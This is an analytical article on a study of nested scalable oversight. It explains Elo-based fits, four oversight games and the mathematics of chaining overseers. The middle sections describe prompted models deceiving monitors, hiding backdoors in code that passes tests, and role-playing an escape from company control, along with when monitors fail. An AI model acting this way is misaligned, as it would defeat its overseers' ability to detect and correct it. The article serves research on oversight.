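Engels and colleagues expected performance to vary with ability in the same general way in every game. Below some level of ability, a player cannot play at all, so small improvements make no difference. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, more ability improves results. Eventually a player may master the game, after which more ability doesn't help. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however intelligent they are.

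They wrote this as a formula for domain Elo, E, as a function of general Elo, g:

E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

The researchers call the curve a double ReLU because it is the difference of two ReLU functions. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. E₁ is the score on the curve's lower plateau, g₁ is the ability at which the score starts to rise, g₂ is the ability at which it stops rising, and α is the slope between g₁ and g₂.

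For example, let E₁ be 900, g₁ be 1150, g₂ be 1350 and α be 2. A model with a general Elo of 1100 scores 900, because both ReLU terms are zero. At 1250 only the first term is above zero, and the score is 900 + 2 × 100 = 1100. At 1400 the terms are 250 and 50, so the score is 900 + 2 × 200 = 1300. Every stronger model also scores 1300, because the two terms then grow at the same rate.

The straight middle section is a simplification, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. The plateaus may also lie outside the range of the models tested. If researchers measured chess skill among MIT undergraduates, they would probably see neither a floor nor a ceiling. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted four shapes to each set of points: a straight line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and the full curve. They chose among them with the Akaike information criterion,

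AIC = 2(k − ln L)

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is how probable the data are under the fit. The lowest score wins. A straight line has two parameters, a line with one plateau has three, and the full curve has four. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it is worth having only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable.

That is a lenient test for 13 or 14 points. Statisticians usually add a correction for small samples, which with 14 points would raise the penalty for choosing the full curve over a straight line from 4 to more than 7. Without the correction, the method is more likely to fit a plateau to noise. The criterion also ranks the four candidates only against each other, so the top-ranked one may still fit badly.

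### Counting to 21

To check the curve, Engels and colleagues chose a game in which they could expect both plateaus. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins.

A player who says "16" can always win, because the opponent must then say a number from 17 to 20, and the player can reach 21 from any of them. By the same reasoning, a player who says "11" can always reach 16, one who says "6" can reach 11, and one who says "1" can reach 6. So the first player can always win by saying "1" and then answering every move so that the two moves add up to five.

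Each model read the rules and wrote a short Python program, and these programs played one another instead of the models playing move by move. A program that crashed or took an invalid input lost, which creates a floor for models that cannot write a working program. A model that finds the best strategy cannot improve, which creates a ceiling.

The results followed the expected pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models. Engels and colleagues suggest these may arise because Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like, not only ability. At the top of the range, one role consistently scored higher than the other, which they attribute to the first player's advantage.

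The check shows that the double ReLU can describe a game whose rules determine its floor and ceiling. It is less informative about oversight, because no one knows a perfect strategy for catching a liar or judging an argument. The ceiling in such games is therefore unknown, and they may not have one.

### Mafia

The four oversight games differ in who plays, how the Guard wins and how much data each result rests on:

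| Game | Guard | Houdini | The Guard wins if | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden Mafia member | The villagers vote the Mafia member out in time | Not reported |
| Debate | A judge | Two debaters with opposite answers | The judge picks the correct answer | 20 questions from each of four collections |
| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A programmer who tries to hide a flaw | The flaw does not work, or the reviewer flags the program | 225 programs |
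| Wargames | A monitor | An AI trying to escape from a company | A third model rules that the AI has not escaped | 50 games per pair |

Mafia is a party game that a group plays by talking. Every night the Mafia member secretly removes a villager. Every day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. The Mafia member wins once the villagers no longer outnumber it.

The instructions to the models imply that Mafia opens with a night. The villagers then get at most two votes, the first among five players and the second among three. A second mistake leaves one villager facing the Mafia member, and the Mafia wins. If each vote removed a survivor at random, the villagers would still win with probability 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15, or about 47%. This does not fit the statement by Engels and colleagues that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate. Luck decides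 many Mafia games, which narrows the difference between good and bad Guards.

In one game of Mafia, with Gemini 2.0 Flash playing every role, a villager named Emma said that a Mafia member in her position would act cooperative and cast doubt on others, exactly as she was doing. She asked Mary, the Mafia member, what she would do differently. Mary avoided answering by complaining that the question was a trap, because any difference would look suspicious.

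Both Guards and Houdinis improved roughly linearly with general ability, but the Guards' slope was steeper. For these models, extra ability helped more with detecting deception than with deceiving, which Engels and colleagues see as good news for oversight.

Even with a steeper line, a weak Guard is still at a disadvantage against a strong Houdini. Suppose the Guards' slope is 1.5, the Houdinis' slope is 1, and a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are equally likely to win. If both gain 100 points of general ability, the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%. If only the Houdini gains them, as when the system being overseen is stronger than its overseer, the Guard's chance falls to 36%.

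Engels and colleagues tested only games with five villagers and one Mafia member, and they warn that several Mafia members, extra roles or villagers of mixed ability might change the slopes. No people played, so the ratings do not show where a human Guard would stand. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) could help with both gaps, since it covers games with two Mafia members and includes a human baseline. It measures how well a player deceives by giving GPT-4 Turbo a cleaned transcript and asking it to name the Mafia pair. *WOLF* (2025), built on the similar game Werewolf, labels individual statements as deceptive or not, using the views of both the speaker and the other players. These labels can separate a convincing lie from a lucky vote, which a win rate cannot do.

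### Debate

Engels and colleagues based their version of debate on an earlier study by other researchers. One model plays both debaters, defending the correct answer on one side and an incorrect one on the other. The judge reads the transcript and picks one of the two answers.

The questions came from four public collections. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, QuALITY has questions about long texts, and PrOntoQA has artificial logic puzzles.

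On TruthfulQA, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that an AI specialised in oversight could stay effective against very persuasive systems. They found similar patterns on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, according to the main text, results mostly did not change with the strength of either the judge or the debater, although an appendix describes the trends on all the datasets as similar.

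The debaters' line is flat because a better model argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, so the improvements cancel out. The result shows that the judge is no worse off when both sides improve together, but not that a stronger AI cannot fool a weaker judge. The danger for a real overseer is a persuasive system facing a weaker opponent, or none, and this game does not include that case.

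The rise in the judges' scores is also ambiguous, because a stronger model knows more facts and may recognise a misconception before either debater has spoken. Its score then reflects its knowledge as well as its ability to weigh arguments. This matters for a superintelligent debater, because the questions people most need answered would be ones the judge cannot answer itself.

Twenty questions is a small sample. If a judge's true win rate against a debater is 50%, the rate measured on 20 questions will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Each judge faced up to 13 debaters, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because all the debaters argued about the same 20 questions.

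The game also assumes the debaters oppose each other. Advanced systems might instead cooperate to mislead the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. Engels and colleagues treat both problems as outside their study.

### Backdoor Code

The third game concerns hidden flaws in software, known as backdoors. The Houdini gets a correct Python program from a collection of competition-level programming problems. It must alter the program so that it still passes its original tests, which the Houdini cannot see, but gives a wrong answer on one input that the Houdini names. The Houdini gets up to five attempts. If none works, the Guard wins automatically. If one works, the Guard reviews the program five times, and the majority verdict counts.

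Guards had a large advantage. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' performance rose steeply with general ability, while the Guards' performance barely changed. If these trends continued, Houdinis would eventually overtake Guards of equal general ability, and Engels and colleagues call the pattern concerning.

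They then looked at why the stronger Houdinis won more often. A Houdini's chance of winning is the product of two others:

P(win) = P(working flaw) × P(Guard misses it, given that it works)

Models with greater general ability were better at producing flaws that worked, but Guards were just as likely to spot a strong model's working flaw as a weak model's. There were exceptions in both directions, and only three Guards caught one particular flaw that ChatGPT-4o wrote.

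Suppose Guards miss 40% of working flaws, regardless of which model writes them. A weak Houdini that produces a working flaw 20% of the time wins 8% of its games, and a strong one that produces one 90% of the time wins 36%. The strong one's rating is about 324 points higher, although it is no better at hiding flaws. No Houdini could win more than 40% of its games, even if it produced a working flaw every time, so Houdini's line would have to flatten out, as the double ReLU allows. The steep slope is therefore a poor guide to models that already write working code nearly every time. Their results depend on whether they learn to hide flaws better, and there was no sign of that among the 14 models.

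In the procedure that Engels and colleagues describe, the Guard reviews a program only after a Houdini has put a working flaw in it. A Guard that flagged every program would win every game, but it would be useless to a company that needs to release software. The Guards' instructions were to let legitimate code through, but the scoring did not penalise false alarms. Some of the Guards' advantage may therefore come from a readiness to flag code rather than skill at finding flaws. Including unaltered programs would have separated the two.

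The flaws were also easier to find than real ones. They only had to get past the automated tests and one AI reviewer, and Engels and colleagues say they were often obvious to humans. Attacks on real software can involve several files and interactions between programs.

### Wargames

Military planners have long used wargames to simulate battles, and researchers have recently used them to explore how an AI crisis might unfold. Engels and colleagues created a wargame for the study, set in 2028 at a fictional company close to building AGI. The Houdini plays the company's AI, whose goal is to escape the company's control, and the Guard plays the system that monitors it.

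A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acts as narrator. In each round, which represents one month, each player sends the narrator five actions. The narrator then writes an account of what happened and tells each player only what that player would know. After five rounds, the narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. There are 13 models and 50 games per pair, for a total of 8,450 games.

According to the paper, Guards improved with general ability, while Houdinis, the escaping AIs, stayed mostly constant. In their online summary, Engels and colleagues wrote that both improved, but that the Guards improved faster and fit their trend line much better. The researchers had expected stronger Houdinis to do better and changed the rules to bring this out, for example by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict. The changes made no significant difference, and the published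 results come from the changed version. They suggest that all the models played Houdini in much the same way, which would explain why the stronger ones did not win more.

The narrator is another possible explanation. It decides which plans succeed, so a Houdini wins by writing a plan that Gemini 2.0 Flash finds plausible. Cleverer plans may not help if the narrator cannot tell them from ordinary ones. The narrator also repeats details across games, such as a scientist called Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the contestants, so it narrated its own games in 25 of the 169 pairings. The researchers could have tested for such effects by replaying some of the games with a different narrator.

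Even a perfect referee would be judging a role-played escape, which is very different from a real one. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model that writes a creative escape plan could carry it out. The same applies to the Guard, because describing a security measure is much easier than running one.

### Designing games that favour the Guard

Engels and colleagues drew two recommendations from the four sets of lines. Oversight should favour the Guard when both sides have equal general ability, meaning that the Guards' line starts higher on the graphs. The Guards' line should also be steep and the Houdinis' line shallow, so that progress in AI helps the overseers more. Backdoor Code meets the first condition but not the second, while Debate, Mafia and Wargames have better slopes.

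This advice is sensible for anyone who can choose the game, but an AI trying to escape oversight would have some choice too. If a company used debate to check its AI's research and code review to check its software, the AI could concentrate on whichever was weaker, so the worst lines would matter rather than the average.

### Prompted deception and older models

In all four games, the Houdini acts as an adversary only because it is prompted to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially over time, but outsiders cannot do that with many of the proprietary models they used. Prompting may understate the danger, because a system with its own reasons to deceive might prepare for longer and reveal less. It can also distort the ratings. Claude 3.5 Haiku openly refused to play one game, but a model that plays half-heartedly gets a low Houdini score, and the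 researchers cannot tell whether it was unwilling or unable to do better.

All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, several generations behind those in use in October 2026. None is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, although such models were already available. Extra time to think could help a Guard examine a program or a Houdini prepare a lie, and the fitted lines do not show which would gain more.

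Some later work draws on the study but does not use its games. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) applies the idea of a capability gap between overseer and overseen to negotiations between language models, with a monitor that looks for deception as they talk. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which used a different set-up, found no detectable link between nine models' general capability and how far each fell short of the best possible monitor, although a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

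## The model of nested oversight and its predictions

The fitted lines from the four games give a Guard's odds of winning a single contest against a Houdini, and those odds are poor if the Houdini is far more capable. Nested scalable oversight replaces that contest with a series of contests between more closely matched opponents. Engels and colleagues built a mathematical model to calculate when this helps and how many steps work best.

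### How the model describes a chain

Suppose people trust one model and want to oversee another that is 500 points higher in general Elo. With two steps, the trusted model first plays Guard against a Houdini 250 points above itself. If it wins, people trust that Houdini too, and it becomes the Guard that oversees the target. The model describes any such chain with five quantities:

- G, the general gap, is the target Houdini's general Elo minus the starting Guard's.
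- D, the domain gap, is the target Houdini's rating in the oversight game minus the starting Guard's rating in that game.
- m_G and m_H are the slopes of the Guards' and Houdinis' lines, meaning the domain Elo that each role gains for every point of general Elo.
- n is the number of steps, all of equal size.

G is always positive, since otherwise people would already have a trusted model at least as capable as the target. D can be negative, because a system may be much more capable in general and still be worse at deceiving than the Guard is at catching it.

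In step j, the Guard is (j − 1)G/n points of general Elo above the starting Guard, and the Houdini is jG/n points above it. The Houdini's lead in domain Elo is then

L_j = D − m_H·G·(1 − j/n) − m_G·G·(j − 1)/n

The middle term subtracts how far this Houdini's domain Elo is below the target's. It is zero in the final step, because the Houdini is then the target itself. The last term subtracts what the Guard has gained by being stronger than the first Guard.

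The Elo formula turns each lead into the Guard's chance of winning that step. The Guards must win every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product

p(n) = ∏ 1/(1 + 10^(L_j/400)), for j from 1 to n

Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, which may not be true of real oversight. Engels and colleagues calculated p(n) for every n from 1 to 20 and called the best number of steps n*.

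If both slopes are 1, the Houdini has the same lead in every step, and the product simplifies to

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

In this version, G − D is the Guard's edge, its domain lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. The Houdini's lead in each step is the step size, G/n, minus that edge.

The model uses only the sloped parts of the double ReLU curves, and Engels and colleagues justify this by considering each plateau. If the starting Guard is already on its ceiling, smarter Guards are no better at the game, so extra steps only add chances to fail and one step is best. If the target Houdini is on its floor, every weaker Houdini plays just as well, so the first step of any chain is as hard as overseeing the target directly, and one step is again best. If the Guard is on its floor or the Houdini is on its ceiling, the player's rating equals the rating at the nearer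 end of the slope, so the calculation can treat the player as if it were there.

### Why two steps can beat one

With G = 500 and D = 300, the target is 300 points ahead in the oversight game, but the Guard has an edge of 200 points at equal general ability. With G = D = 400, the Guard has no edge. The table gives the Houdini's lead in each step and the chance that the Guards win every step:

| Steps | Lead (G = 500, D = 300) | Chain succeeds | Lead (G = D = 400) | Chain succeeds |
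|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 400 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 18.4% | 200 | 5.8% |
| 3 | −33 | 16.4% | 133 | 3.2% |
| 4 | −75 | 13.5% | 100 | 1.7% |

Two steps are best in the first game, and one is best in the second. In both games, adding steps makes each contest easier but creates more points where the chain can fail.

The even game shows the cost of splitting on its own. A 400-point lead gives the Houdini odds of 10 to 1. Halving the lead to 200 points reduces the odds to about 3.16 to 1, the square root of 10. The chance of winning both steps is

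1/(1 + 3.16)² = 1/(1 + 6.32 + 10) = 5.8%

The 10 corresponds to losing both steps and equals the odds against the Guard in the single contest. The additional 6.32 comes from the two ways to win one step and lose the other. Splitting an even game therefore keeps the original odds against the Guard and adds ways to fail.

In the first game, the Guard's 200-point edge applies at every step. Without it, a single 500-point step would give the Houdini odds of 17.8 to 1. The edge divides these odds by 3.16, leaving 5.62 to 1 and a 15.1% chance that oversight succeeds. With two steps, the edge divides the odds of losing both, relative to winning both, by 3.16 twice, so they fall to 1.78 to 1. The two ways of losing exactly one step add 2.67, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.67 + 1.78), or 18.4%. A third step lowers the chance of success because the extra ways to fail outweigh the gain from applying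 the edge again.

The same algebra shows how large the edge must be. Two steps beat one only if

10^((D − G)/400) < 1 − 2/10^(G/800)

For two steps to beat one, the Guard needs an edge of at least 112 points at a general gap of 500 points, and about 174 at a gap of 400. Below a gap of about 241 points the right-hand side is negative, so two steps never beat one, however much the game favours the Guard.

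### The three limiting results

No formula gives n* exactly, so Engels and colleagues worked out what happens in three extreme cases, keeping both slopes at 1.

**The game is very hard for the Houdini.** Here D is far below zero. Each step rarely fails, so the chain's chance of failure is close to the sum of the chances at each step:

n × 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)

More steps increase the first factor and reduce the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance point

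n* = G·ln(10)/400

which is about one step for every 174 points of general gap. For a gap of 1,500 points it gives 8.63, and the best whole number is 9.

The benefit can be very large in this case. If G is 1,500 and D is −1,200, a single step fails about once in 1,000 attempts, while a nine-step chain fails about four times in a million. But this requires the Guard to have a 2,700-point edge. In their online summary, Engels and colleagues describe this limit as "very hard oversight games", but it is the easiest case for the overseer.

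**The game is very hard for the Guard.** When D is very large, the Guard's chance in each step is close to 10^(−L/400). The chances multiply, so each extra step divides the overall chance of success by about 10^((D − G)/400). For example, if D is 1,200 and G is 400, one step succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and two steps succeed about once in 100,000. So n* is 1, and even the best strategy is very likely to fail.

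**The two gaps are equal.** When D = G, the game is even at equal ability, as in the 400-point example, and n* is again 1. Engels and colleagues prove this with calculus, but the expansion used above also proves it for any number of steps. If r is the odds against the Guard in each of n steps, the Guard wins all n with probability 1/(1 + r)^n and wins the single contest with probability 1/(1 + r^n). For n > 1, (1 + r)^n expands to 1 + r^n plus other positive terms, so the single contest always gives the Guard the better chance.

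This argument also covers games in which the Houdini has the edge, because r^n is then even larger than the odds in the single contest. In Engels and colleagues' numerical results, one step always appeared best in such games, and the expansion proves it. The line D = G is also a true boundary for large gaps. At a general gap of 2,000 points, a Guard edge of slightly more than one point makes two steps better than one.

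### Why a larger gap can make oversight easier

Engels and colleagues calculated the best strategy for general gaps from 0 to 2,000 points and domain gaps from −2,000 to 2,000. One counterintuitive result is that, at a fixed domain gap, the Guard's chances improve as the general gap grows.

In the formula, the Houdini's lead with one step is D, so the general gap G has no effect. With more steps, the lead is D − G(1 − 1/n), which falls as G rises. If D stays at 300 and G rises from 500 to 1,000, the best success rate rises from 18.4%, with two steps, to about 76%, with six.

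The target in the second case is no harder an opponent, because its rating in the oversight game has not changed. It needs 1,000 points of extra general ability, instead of 500, to get the same 300-point domain lead. Such a game favours the Guard more, because the Guard's advantage at equal general ability is 700 points instead of 200, and this advantage applies at every step of the chain.

When a company oversees a stronger system in the same game, the edge stays the same and D rises along with G. With an edge of 200 points, the best success rate falls from 18.4% to 3.4% as the general gap grows from 500 to 1,000, even though the chain now has four steps. The result about a fixed domain gap therefore compares different games, and it is no reason to expect that smarter systems will be easier to oversee.

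### The predictions for the four games

To apply the model to their games, Engels and colleagues placed every Guard and Houdini exactly on the lines fitted to the game results. They also assumed that neither line levels off, and where a fit had a slightly negative slope they set it to zero, because they considered it an artefact of an essentially flat line. Engels and colleagues report these success rates for a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps in each game:

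| Game | Predicted success | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

These predictions are calculated from single games, because nobody ran a chain of nested oversight. A gap of 400 points is larger than the gap between any two models in the study.

Even with the best number of steps, the rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to the 9.1% for a single contest against an opponent with a 400-point domain lead. The rates also fall as the gap widens, and Engels and colleagues write in the online summary that the chance of success in their games quickly falls to about zero once the gap passes roughly 1,000 points.

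An earlier version of the paper gave 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, so the revision changed these figures little. Both versions rest on the same kind of games and the same straight-line fits, so their agreement does not mean that the figures are accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

Engels and colleagues intend for developers to measure the two slopes for the oversight technique they plan to use, assume that the lines continue, and calculate the best number of steps. They say that the slopes for techniques developers actually use are still unknown, so whether scalable oversight will work in practice remains an open question.

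### Reading the Debate figure

Debate looks several times safer than the other games mostly because its judge has only two answers to choose from. A judge that ignored the debate and guessed at random would be right half the time. The judge's predicted accuracy is 51.7%, which is 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, or 3.4% of the distance from guessing to a perfect record. If the debates had offered four answers, guessing would have scored 25%.

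The Elo formula has no such floor, so the predicted chance of success falls towards zero as the debaters' lead grows, although a judge that knew it was outmatched could always toss a coin. A predicted rate well below 50% in a single debate would mean that the judge was being misled so reliably that it would do better to ignore the debate.

If each judge decided by coin flip, the chance that all of them were right would fall with each added step, to 25% for two judges and 12.5% for three.

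Engels and colleagues also report that the best number of steps in Debate rises with the general gap, as it does in Mafia and Wargames. They suggest this is because the Guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis'. Stronger Guards then have a large advantage, so the chain can take more steps without reducing its overall chance of success.

The product formula doesn't support this explanation if the debaters' line is flat, as the main text describes it. With m_H = 0, every debater has the same domain rating as the target, so in the first step the starting judge faces a lead of D, just as it would with no chain. The later judges are stronger, but their chances of success are still below 100%, so multiplying by them reduces the total. One step is therefore best at every gap, however steep the judges' line is. Engels and colleagues consider this case, in which all the Houdinis have the same rating,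 in their analysis of the plateaus.

A flat line would also make D the same for every general gap, so the predicted success rate would stay at 51.7% however strong the debaters became.

Nesting helps the starting Guard only by giving it a weaker first opponent, which requires the Houdinis' line to rise. A small slope is enough if the gap is large. Suppose the judges' slope is 1, the debaters' slope is 0.1, and the two sides are even at the starting judge's level. At a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 44% of the time and two steps 34%. At 2,000 points, one step succeeds 24% of the time, two steps 36% and three steps 39%. All five rates are below 50%. A slight upward slope in the fitted debater line could therefore explain the reported rise in the number of steps, but the steeper Guard line alone cannot.

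The explanation works in Mafia, where both lines rise. The Guards' advantage grows at each level, so the later steps are easier and oversight is most likely to fail at the first. Dividing a larger gap into more steps makes the first step smaller.

### Why two steps suit Backdoor Code only in the middle

In Backdoor Code, the best number of steps instead goes from one to two and then back to one as the general gap grows. Engels and colleagues call the range where two steps are best a "Goldilocks zone". They trace it to the shape of the lines, since the Houdinis start lower than the Guards but improve faster.

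In a hypothetical example, the Guards' slope is 1, the Houdinis' slope is 2, and the starting Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini at its own level. That advantage shrinks by one point for every point of general Elo gained, so the two lines cross 400 points above the start.

| General gap | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.0% | 48.6% | 42.7% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
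| 800 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

At a gap of 200 points, a single step is even, and splitting it gains too little to justify the extra risk. At 400 points, the first of two steps is even, because the Guard's edge cancels out the Houdini's extra ability. In the second step, the new Guard still has an edge of 200 points and faces a Houdini that leads by 200 instead of 400. At 800 points, the second Guard is at the point where the lines cross, so it has no edge against a target 400 points above it in general Elo and 800 points ahead in the game.

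The upper end of the range follows a general rule. Engels and colleagues repeated their calculations with slopes of 1, 2 and 3 and found that one step was always best once D exceeded G multiplied by the average of the two slopes. The sum of the leads over n steps explains this:

L_1 + … + L_n = D + (n − 1)(D − m·G)

where m is the average slope. If D is at least m·G, the leads in a chain add up to at least D. The odds against winning them all are then at least as bad as the odds in a single contest, even before counting the ways to lose only some of the steps.

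In the invented example, D is 2G − 400 and the average slope is 1.5, so the rule takes effect at a gap of 800 points. Any game in which Houdinis improve faster than Guards eventually reaches such a point, because each additional point of general gap raises D by m_H but raises the limit only by the average slope. When Guards improve faster, as in Mafia, D grows more slowly than the limit, and long chains remain useful.

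The range would disappear if the Guards' line were completely flat. A newly trusted model would then be no better at reviewing code than the model that had reviewed it, and the last Guard would face the full domain gap D. In Backdoor Code the line is nearly flat, so promoting a stronger reviewer helps little. Under the nested oversight model, improving the reviewers at a given level of general ability helps more in such a game than adding more of them to the chain.

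## Tests of the assumptions behind the oversight model

The success rates that Engels and colleagues calculated, from 9.4% for Wargames to 51.7% for Debate, depend on assumptions that their games did not test. The rates hold only if the fitted lines continue beyond the range of models used to fit them, a model that loses to a Guard becomes a trustworthy Guard itself, and the outcome of one step does not affect the next. The ratings also come from models that were prompted to deceive. Other groups' research bears on most of these assumptions, though little of it discusses the MIT study directly.

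### Predicting beyond the tested models

The 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so even the predictions for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines past the data. Engels and colleagues expect oversight to fail almost every time when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, which is more than three times the range they tested.

A fitted line becomes less certain further from the data. With 14 models at these ratings, the standard error of the line at rating x is

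s√(1/14 + (x − 1227)²/84,900)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, 1227 is the models' average rating, and 84,900 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Suppose s is 50 points of domain Elo. The error is then about 13 points in the middle of the data, but 95 points for a Houdini 400 points above ChatGPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. An error of 95 points either way would change a 10% chance of winning a single contest to 6% or 16%.

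That calculation still assumes a straight line. In the researchers' theory, skill at a game can level off, but their predictions assume that it never does. In an even game where both slopes are 1, a Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it wins 9.1% of the time. If Houdinis' skill leveled off 100 points above the Guard's, the chance would be 36%. If Guards' skill leveled off instead, that contest would be no harder for the Guard, but promoting stronger Guards would no longer help.

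Researchers could now test a gap of this size directly. In a 2026 price comparison, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506, which is 403 points above Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model in the MIT study. The comparison is approximate because Elo fits determine only the differences between models, and the zero point may have moved since 2025. Having both models play the four games would show how far apart they are in each one.

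### What Chatbot Arena measures

Engels and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena as a reasonably reliable but imperfect measure of general intelligence. The site's published uncertainty for their 14 models is only 2 to 8 points. The uncertainty is small because many people voted, and it doesn't measure whether their votes tracked ability.

The main criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed two million contests between 243 models. It found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a random scoring error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

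Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which developers can use for training. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete there, and they disclose this.

The site's operators rejected the findings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. According to The Decoder, the operators also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that people like best. This is a fair defence of a popularity ranking, but such a ranking is less useful for measuring intelligence, because a model can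 gain votes by matching users' tastes without becoming more capable.

The size of these distortions matters more for the MIT study than who was right. Llama 4 was not among the 14 models, and a bias of 20 points is small compared with a range of 274. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can reorder the top of the ranking, but models there are often nearly tied, so swapping two of them would barely change a line fitted across the whole range.

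Larger random errors in Arena scores, the horizontal variable, would make the fitted lines too shallow. If the scores typically missed true ability by 40 points, the slopes would be about a quarter too low. Both lines would flatten by the same proportion, so the comparison between Guards and Houdinis would still hold, but the predicted gap in domain Elo would be wrong.

Arena has since tightened its rules. A policy it published in April (Arena, 2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is the one they will release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May the site began counting votes from a new kind of contest, with longer and harder prompts and more coding. The site also corrected these votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.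 Such changes may improve the ranking, but they make scores from different years harder to compare.

Arena scores may not work for the systems the theory is meant for, because they depend on people being able to tell which of two answers is better. If voters cannot evaluate either system's answers, their votes may reflect style alone. The general gap between a human-level overseer and a superintelligence may therefore have no meaningful value on this scale.

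### From a caught model to a trusted one

In nested oversight, a Houdini that loses to its Guard becomes the next Guard, but the games measure only whether the Guard wins. When the villagers vote out the Mafia member, they identify a liar but don't change the model, so its loss is a poor reason to make it the next Guard.

The model therefore needs another stage between steps, in which developers use what the Guard learned to make the Houdini trustworthy. Several things would have to go right:

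1. The Guard's verdicts have to become a training signal, or a reason to discard the model and build another.
2. Training has to change how the model behaves when nobody is checking, and not only teach it to avoid what the Guard can detect.
3. Developers need separate evidence that this has happened, because a model that had merely learned to satisfy the Guard would pass the Guard's test.
4. The retrained model has to remain capable enough to oversee the next one, and willing to try.

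The MIT study covers none of these stages because it deliberately leaves out oversight methods that involve training. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat training on a weaker model's labels as another game and calculate ratings for it. That would bring the first stage into their framework, but a rating for task performance would provide little information about the second and third.

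The advantage of two steps over one depends on the hand-over between them. With a general gap of 500 points and a domain gap of 300, two steps succeed 18.4% of the time and one step 15.1%, assuming a beaten Houdini always becomes a trustworthy Guard. If that happens only with probability a, and an untrustworthy Guard always lets the target through, the two-step chain succeeds with probability 0.184a. It then beats the single step only if a is above about 82%.

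Unreliable hand-overs do more harm in longer chains. In the example most favourable to nesting, a nine-step chain fails about four times in a million, compared with one in 1,000 for a single step. But nine steps require eight hand-overs, and if each works 99% of the time, at least one fails in about 7.7% of chains, which is far worse than using no chain.

In another respect the model may be too pessimistic, because it treats one lost game as the end of oversight. A company would normally check a system many times. If a Guard had a 13.5% chance of catching a hostile system in each independent check, it would have about a 94% chance of catching the system at least once in 20 checks. Catching it once would give the company a strong reason not to deploy it.

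Repeated checks help only if a missed attempt does no lasting damage and the Guard rarely accuses honest systems. A Guard with a 5% false alarm rate would have a 64% chance of flagging an honest system at least once in 20 independent checks. The owners would also learn only which systems to reject, and they would still need one they could trust.

The closest evidence on training comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student model trained on a weaker teacher model's answers can outperform the teacher. In 180 training runs with 12 pairs of models, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the student gained more when its knowledge differed more from the teacher's. This is encouraging for weak supervisors, but the experiments measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, so they do not show whether the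 student would share its teacher's aims.

### Shared mistakes

The product formula also assumes that the steps are independent. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so their mistakes may coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

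Goel and colleagues found the same trend with another measure, and tested whether similar mistakes affect how models judge each other. Nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

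Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that models from each of four open-model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A Guard may therefore be more lenient with a model from its own family than its rating predicts.

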